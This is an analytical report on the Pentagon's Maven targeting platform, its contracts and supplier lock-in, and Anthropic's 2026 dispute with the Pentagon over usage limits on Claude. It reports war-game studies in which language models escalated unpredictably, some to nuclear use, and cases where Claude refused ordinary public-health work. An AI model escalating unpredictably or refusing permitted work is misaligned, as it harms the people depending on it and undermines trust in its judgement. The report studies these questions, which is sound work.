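American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. For commercial satellite imagery, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, an imaging company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer at the Pentagon, wanted AI to do the initial review. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, asked for a demonstration, and a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 towards one, according to Lawfare.

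In 2017, Work put Cukor in charge of a new team. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Cukor already knew Palantir from 2011, when he helped US forces in Afghanistan adopt its data software. The software once showed that they had raided a single location at least 20 times.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how Project Maven moved from analyzing video to directing fire. The Army first offered an intelligence brigade as a partner, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence to weapons. He found support in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, and its artillery staff tried the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that ended with soldiers using the new version in an exercise. Some soldiers at first thought the AI was useless for artillery.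 The change also diverted money from the intelligence agencies' plans.

At least 21 companies took part. The contractor ECS Federal recruited and dropped them as needed, and sometimes gave two of them the same task. Palantir started as one of these suppliers and became joint lead contractor as its software became the main interface soldiers used. Some companies began work before they had a contract, or accepted a loss. Probasco takes this as evidence that they were not "only in it for the money", and the employees she interviewed spoke enthusiastically about the mission. But a company that expected large orders to go to whoever supplied the interface would also have accepted early losses. Probasco acknowledges that smaller firms could not afford to do so.

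### How the system works

In 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes this number from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. Maven puts them on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces.

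Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles, and the interface draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the next steps. Three mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a "detection" and moved it into a targeting workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The software then ranks the aircraft and other units that could attack the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

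Since late 2024, Maven has included a large language model, so staff can query the data in ordinary English. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

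A person can intervene at several points. An analyst checks the label, a user decides whether to treat the object as a target, and the chain of command approves the request to strike. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. By this description, Maven is a decision-support system, so the Pentagon's special review for autonomous weapons does not apply to it.

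Palantir's statement is accurate about who gives the order, but the software has already narrowed the choice by then, as in the launcher example. The statement also suits the company commercially, because it can advertise Maven's speed while the customer is responsible for each strike.

In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said that a program that shows commanders the situation and proposes targets is fundamentally different from one through which they direct attacks, and that Maven might move from the first role into the second. If users can order a strike inside Maven, as CSIS describes, it already has both roles.

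### Contracts, spending and users

Most of the sums announced for Maven are ceilings rather than money spent, as is the $20 billion in Anduril's Army agreement. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to expand Maven to thousands of users in five major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The first order was for $153 million, Defense Daily reported. A year later officials added $795 million to the ceiling because they expected demand to grow (DefenseScoop, 2025, *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*). By September 2025 they had committed $292.7 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. That was 23% of the new ceiling and 61% of the old one, so the Pentagon had raised the ceiling well before it needed to.

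Palantir was the only bidder for this contract, according to HigherGov, because the contract followed on from a successful prototype. Companies had competed in the exercises, when the sums were small, and Palantir's success there meant it did not have to compete for the much larger production contract.

The Army then merged 75 contracts involving Palantir's products into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement covers all of Palantir's commercial products (U.S. Army, 2025), so the $10 billion limit is not specific to Maven. One Maven order under the agreement, in January 2026, was worth up to $3.2 million, according to HigherGov.

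| Date | Agreement or request | Headline figure | Known commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Maven contract, five years | Up to $480 million | First order of $153 million | Defense Daily |
| May 2025 | Same contract, higher ceiling | Up to $1.275 billion | $292.7 million by September 2025 | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | Army agreement for Palantir products, up to ten years | Up to $10 billion | An undisclosed minimum | Breaking Defense |
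| 2026 | Maven's share of one programme in the 2027 budget request | More than $1.5 billion | Depends on Congress | DefenseScoop |

NATO bought its own version in March 2025, as NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced. The purchase, also made without a competition, took six months and was one of the quickest in the alliance's history, according to Janes. Neither side disclosed the price.

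The largest change came on 9 March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. This status gives a programme its own continuing budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million in fiscal year 2025 and $240 million in 2026 on the programme that pays for Maven licences. In the budget request that followed Feinberg's order, it asked for more than $2 billion for 2027, and it plans to ask for at least $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. The total is about $9.6 billion over five years, though some of it would pay for cloud computing and other companies' software.

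Probasco told DefenseScoop that Palantir probably wanted the new status and that it was good for business, but that Maven had not needed it. She thought Maven had spread so fast because it had so little formal structure. But the armed services had not organised proper training and maintenance, and she thought the new status would push them to do so.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Probasco attributes the growth to people liking the software. The early growth supports her, because commands were adopting Maven while it still lacked a permanent budget, which is good evidence that it met a need.

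Later user numbers are weaker evidence, because some Marines have to use Maven whether or not it is good. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that about 5,500 Marines had used the software by the summer of 2026. In October, a new licence let Marines at every level of the listed commands open accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. DefenseScoop reports that the Corps has also made an app inside Maven compulsory for situation reports.

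### What the performance figures measure

The best-known claim about Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco writes that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. She was studying how the Army developed the software, not testing it, and she relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on watching one exercise. She does not explain how anyone compared the two groups' performance. The comparison is also between an exercise with practice targets and a war that began two decades earlier. Better computers and communications would have reduced the number of staff needed even without AI. The Army could have isolated Maven's contribution by giving another 20 people modern maps and messaging but no target detection.

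Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people divided this work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Most of the other claims are also about speed. Stanley says work that used to take hours now takes minutes. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. Both men had worked on the programme they were describing.

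The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Stanley gave Maven part of the credit. These totals cannot show how many of the strikes Maven made possible, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and on target lists that planners drew up before the war.

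They also do not show how many strikes hit the right targets. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one. Klare notes that news organisations documented the destruction of civilian sites, including a school in Minab where more than 170 people died, though officials doubted that new technology had caused that error.

In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. The models have probably improved since then, but the result shows why the human check mattered. A single percentage also combines different errors, such as missing a launcher, which the enemy can keep firing, and mistaking a crane lorry for one. Even a perfect score for recognising vehicles would not measure harm to civilians nearby.

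CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, because the interface lets people check the AI's labels quickly. But CSIS gives no error rates, and quick checks can be careless. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

Better evidence probably exists inside the programme, which hired the company MORSE to test the algorithms continuously. Probasco also reports that soldiers in the exercises noticed when changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and that operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is encouraging because it shows that automation bias is not inevitable, but these soldiers had the developers beside them and were not under fire.

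In his memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. When DefenseScoop asked the 11 combatant commands about the transition, most declined to comment or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security.

### The case for a single platform

The military has good reasons to want one system. Before Maven, analysts worked with machines that could not exchange data, and some collected printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said staff spent 97% of their time gathering information and 3% analysing it. Stanley described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Probasco notes that this manual process left room for mistakes, so connecting the systems could make strikes safer as well as faster. A common platform also lets allies look at the same map, while each sees only what its clearance allows.

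Cost is another argument for buying from Palantir. The Army gets bulk discounts, as it does from Anduril, and no longer pays resellers' fees on dozens of separate contracts. Supporters also point out that Palantir's software works with existing equipment and saves the military from building a new system, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026).

The Pentagon could in principle have had most of these benefits without relying on one company, by owning a common data format and letting several suppliers build on it. But Palantir had a working product while the Pentagon was still planning how to connect the services' sensors and weapons. The Pentagon had been trying to connect them since 2019, and the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that it still had no framework to guide the work.

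### How lock-in develops

Supplier lock-in occurs when switching suppliers costs so much that a customer stays even if a better option is available. Maven's lock-in comes from a series of decisions, most of them sensible on their own.

Engineers have to connect each data source to Maven and convert its contents into a form the software can use. According to the Marine Corps, the Defense Department owns the data and the interfaces. But Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, and the government got only the Maven-specific logic built on it, according to *Project Maven*, a Wikipedia article copied on updategamers.netlify.app. A new supplier could therefore receive the data but would have to rebuild much of what makes it useful.

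Palantir says it wants to incorporate any sensor or AI tool that the government buys, and the Pentagon pays outside firms to write applications for Maven. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on any single tool. In 2026, for example, it set out to replace Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, while keeping Maven. But every application that runs on Maven adds to the cost of leaving it.

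Training also ties staff to the software. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises, reports in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) that it has taught its staff to use Maven and is building it into those exercises. If 100,000 users each needed a week to learn a replacement, the retraining alone would take about 2,000 years of working time. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A headquarters that has shrunk its targeting staff to 20 people can't easily go back to methods that needed 2,000.

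The last step was to give Maven a budget line in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Its supporters no longer have to keep finding money for it, as they did when it was an experiment, and opponents now have to argue for taking the money out. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that Maven was "in as permanent a position as a program can get".

All this would make it harder to stop using Maven later. In 2018 the Pentagon could have ended the project and gone back to having analysts watch the video themselves. Suppose an investigation in 2029 finds that Maven often mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers. If the fault lay in one model, commanders could switch that model off. If it lay in how the platform combined data or ranked targets, they would have to give up their common map and situation reports along with the targeting tool, possibly during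 a war. Most would probably keep using the platform and wait for Palantir to correct the fault. Palantir would be under less pressure to do so quickly than a supplier whose customer could leave.

The Army disputes that it is locked in to Palantir. Danielle Moyer, who oversaw its agreement with the company, said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) that after buying an undisclosed minimum, the Army could leave "without any repercussions" if a better offer appeared. This protects it from paying for unwanted software, but it would still have to pay to reconnect its data and retrain its staff, and it would need another supplier. Pierre Vandier, the NATO admiral responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, said he knew of no real competitor to Palantir, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*. He thought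 NATO could reduce the risk by pressing companies to make their systems work together, so that members could switch suppliers.

Some European governments are trying to create an alternative to Maven. France is testing a system called Arcadia and offering it to allies, but the German government worries that adopting it would only replace one dependency with another, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Poland chose Maven in 2026, in a five-year deal worth about $300 million. According to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*, Poland's defence minister said that the Polish military alone would hold the keys, servers and data. That arrangement should protect Poland's secrets, but the country will presumably still need Palantir for updates and repairs.

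NATO is using a competition to choose its air command software. According to NCIA, it hired Anduril, Palantir and Athea to run their products in NATO's own environments, and will compare them in realistic missions before asking for final offers. NATO will therefore see how the products perform while it can still turn a supplier down. It then plans to choose a single product for the long term, so before it signs, it will have to secure any terms it wants on data rights and the cost of leaving.

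## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon can consider replacing Anthropic's Claude inside Maven because other companies sell models that could do similar work. A supplier that refuses some military use may therefore lose the order to a competitor that gives the military what it wanted. Google faced this problem in 2018, as did Anthropic in 2026, when more money was at stake and the Pentagon was prepared to punish a refusal.

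### Google's pledge

In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, and some resigned. In June, Google's managers decided not to renew the contract and published principles for the company's work on AI. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue helping armed forces in areas such as training and cybersecurity.

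Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win. They may well have believed this, but competition between firms had changed too. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, so Anthropic, a smaller rival, was already selling in a market that Google had partly closed to itself. Before 2024, few armies were buying general-purpose models, so the promise had probably cost Google little revenue.

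### Four contracts and one clause

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records about the deals that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information, and the Pentagon expected the companies to influence how it used their models. It was willing to take advice from their engineers, but it would not let a company forbid a use.

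The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, which it reached through partnerships with Palantir and Amazon, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

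In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked for a lawful-use clause, which lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits set by the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's written policy, which left negotiators little room for compromise.

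### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. Amodei noted that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

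On 26 February Amodei refused. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either of the company's two concerns, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and went further, writing that no company that did business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

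OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced wider deals to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The suppliers included Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

Negotiations continued into March. On 2 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close".

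### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not its suppliers, should have the authority to decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set legal limits, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier could add its own rules to the law, the military would have to follow different policies for different suppliers, and a company could change its policy after a change of owner. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

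Officials also had the practical worry that Claude might refuse at a bad moment. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not wait for the company to answer if enemy drones were ninety seconds away. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer, of the conservative America First Policy Institute, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a tool creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

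The Pentagon buys through contractors, many of which make weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November 2026 CNBC interview in which Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint is broader than the dispute in the court record, which concerned only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

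Amodei accepted much of the argument about authority. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company was refusing to supply its product for two purposes, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

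He gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was that existing law had not anticipated AI. An agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements, purchases and contacts, but in the past it would not have had enough analysts to combine them for millions of citizens. A model could do this cheaply, so a use could be lawful even though Congress had never considered it.

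Anthropic's reason for refusing on weapons weakens as models improve, while its reason for refusing on surveillance grows stronger, because more capable models make surveillance more effective. In a few years, Anthropic may therefore find its refusal on weapons harder to defend than its refusal on surveillance.

The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, and the Pentagon was fighting for the principle that a supplier must not set such limits. That principle is serious and gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, but it is a poor reason to stop Anthropic from selling to a contractor's accounting department.

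Neither limit would have stopped commanders from using Claude to plan strikes, as they already did. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. This kind of strike planning is decision support, which the ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not cover. If Anthropic had won on every point, officers could still have approved strikes from a list Claude helped draw up, with as little time for each one as before.

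### Whether the models are too unreliable

Anthropic based its claim about reliability on its own training and testing. The court record partly supports the claim. Neither side disputed that language models can depart from their developers' goals or make skewed judgements, or that these risks grow when a model acts with little supervision. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

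*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations where they ran eight fictional countries that could trade, negotiate, arm or attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and their choices varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the discussion.

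A more recent study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used stronger models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model gave way completely. OpenAI's model was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline. That last result is the most troubling for reliability, because a model that behaved well in weeks of military testing without a deadline could become aggressive when a commander set one.

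These results support Anthropic only in part. No real lives were at stake in the war games, and the rules of a war game can reward escalation. Payne had no human players to compare with the models, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. More importantly, the studies tested the kind of judgement a head of state needs. An autonomous weapon has to distinguish a rocket launcher from a crane lorry through smoke while the enemy tries to deceive it, and a war game does not measure that skill.

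Large language models are also an unlikely choice for a small drone's guidance computer, which runs specialised image-recognition software. They would more plausibly direct a group of weapons from a headquarters, deciding which weapon should attack which target. The studies are more relevant to that role, since it would involve weighing risks and responding to an enemy's moves. On the whole, they make it reasonable to doubt that a frontier model would behave predictably there. A trial in which models and trained officers chose targets from the same misleading data would be much better evidence.

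If the claim about reliability is right, it applies just as much to Anthropic's competitors, so a general who replaces Claude with another company's model removes a contractual limit without solving the technical problem.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had found a better way to deal with them. It named three "red lines", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI’s statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces. The military would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract language published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is weaker. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation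 or Pentagon policy requires human control.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. Because of the condition in that last clause, the clause does not appear to forbid a weapon from choosing its own targets where the directive permits it. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, but the Pentagon is bound by that requirement whether or not a supplier's contract mentions it.

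OpenAI also said the contract fixed the law as it stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the published wording with Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on American contract law, and concludes that OpenAI is probably wrong. If so, the Pentagon can relax OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own directive.

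OpenAI has stronger means of enforcement. It provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on drones or other devices in the field. It also runs its own safety software around the models and says it can check independently whether users cross its red lines. According to Lin, Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or enforce its usage policy by technical means.

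| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | A red line against mass domestic surveillance |
| If Pentagon policy changes | The limit stays | The limit probably changes too, on Howard and Versweyveld's reading |
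| Means of noticing a breach | None of its own | Its own monitoring software, which it can update |

The comparison makes the Pentagon's stated fear of interference hard to understand. OpenAI runs and updates software around a live military service, so it has more technical opportunity to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon punished Anthropic. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about a supplier's written claim to set limits than about its ability to enforce them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day it took Anthropic's customer, but the wording of OpenAI's contract gives his criticism some support.

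The Intercept's records suggest that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse to do what users asked. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an amended version of OpenAI's contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, three weeks before Anthropic's deadline, representatives of OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document that seems to accept an amendment with the same number.

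OpenAI denies that it agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract left it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon clearly asked for the phrase, since OpenAI says so too, but it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted it.

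The request may have been innocent. Models sometimes refuse harmless work because it resembles something dangerous, and military analysts often need to ask about explosives. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a general instruction to refuse as little as possible would also remove refusals that protect people, and nobody could see this change in the model by reading the contract.

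### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts in March 2026 because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the laws. The older law, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

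In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that a company openly negotiating its terms was not the kind of saboteur that section 3252 describes, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied largely on the order of events. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute. He announced it the day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had written the justification.

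The justification also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to a model once the military had installed it, and this evidence went unanswered. A week later Michael spoke only of the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead.

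On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works. He read the law as applying to what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had built its contractual limits into Claude. He also rejected the claim of retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential.

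The two courts disagreed largely because they were applying different statutes, but they also read the facts differently. Lin described the limits as purely contractual, while Katsas pointed to occasions when Claude had refused work for government users. The refusal that the government kept citing before Lin happened at the public health agency, where staff were using the commercial model, so it is weak evidence of how the version built for national security would behave in a war. Katsas's general point about refusals is stronger, because Anthropic does train values into its models and no tester can try every situation in advance. But every other developer also trains its models to refuse some things, so by this reasoning the Pentagon could designate any of them.

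Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in her dissent. She thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that any contractor might now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling removed the wider ban, including Hegseth's order that contractors have no dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had not defended that order as written. They told the court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

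Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. Vincent reports that they pointed out that no other court can revisit such designations, so the decision applies nationwide.

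On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December 2026.

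### Whether keeping limits pays

A game with two players shows how competition could force suppliers to give up their limits. Two firms sell similar models to the military, and each decides whether to keep its limits or drop them. If both keep them, the military has to accept limits and each firm earns 5. If only one drops them, it wins nearly all the orders and earns 8, while the other earns nothing. If both drop them, they share the orders, compete on price and earn 3 each.

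A firm earns 3 more by dropping its limits, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept them. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or careless, as long as each expects the other to sell.

Now suppose that keeping limits also brings in 4 from civilian customers because they trust the firm more. A firm that keeps its limits then earns 9 instead of 8 if its rival keeps them too, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival drops them, so both firms keep theirs. In a third case, civilian customers notice the limits only when a competitor has none, so a firm earns the extra 4 only if it keeps its limits and its rival does not.

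| Version of the game | Firm's choice | Earns if rival keeps limits | Earns if rival drops limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military sales only | Keep | 5 | 0 |
| | Drop | 8 | 3 |
| Bonus of 4 for any firm that keeps limits | Keep | 9 | 4 |
| | Drop | 8 | 3 |
| Bonus of 4 only for a firm that keeps them alone | Keep | 5 | 4 |
| | Drop | 8 | 3 |

In the third version, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. One sells to the military without limits and the other builds its reputation on refusing.

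Anthropic's accounts suggest that civilian business mattered more to it than military orders. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to its share prospectus, as described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In November 2026, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling was in force, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in its stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A game that includes only military sales leaves out most of what Anthropic had to gain or lose.

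Customers may have chosen the company for its models rather than its limits, and investors may have expected it to settle with the government. The prospectus figure also leaves out sales to defence contractors and other firms that serve the government. Anthropic told Lin's court that a full ban would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the dispute meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave these figures while seeking the court's protection, but the government offered nothing to rebut them.

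The Pentagon was also a player, and it could change the payoffs. In the second version of the game, a firm gains only 1 more by keeping limits than by dropping them. If the customer can impose a penalty of 2 on any firm that keeps them, dropping them becomes the better choice again. Hegseth's original order would have imposed a very large penalty, because it extended to the civilian business that made refusal affordable. Lin's ruling reduced the penalty, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps part of it in place, and any supplier now writing its terms has to take that into account.

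The third version comes closest to the outcome, in which Anthropic held out and the other large labs signed. OpenAI fits it less well, because it advertised its own red lines and says it turned down the request for minimal refusals. It evidently saw some value in being known for limits. Part of that value may be in keeping staff, since losing researchers can hurt a lab more than losing a contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, eight years after Google's staff pushed the company out of Maven.

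The game also assumes that firms care only about money. Anthropic argued that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose, and it might have refused even at a loss. A single dispute cannot show whether the company acted from conviction or financial interest, particularly when both were reasons to refuse.

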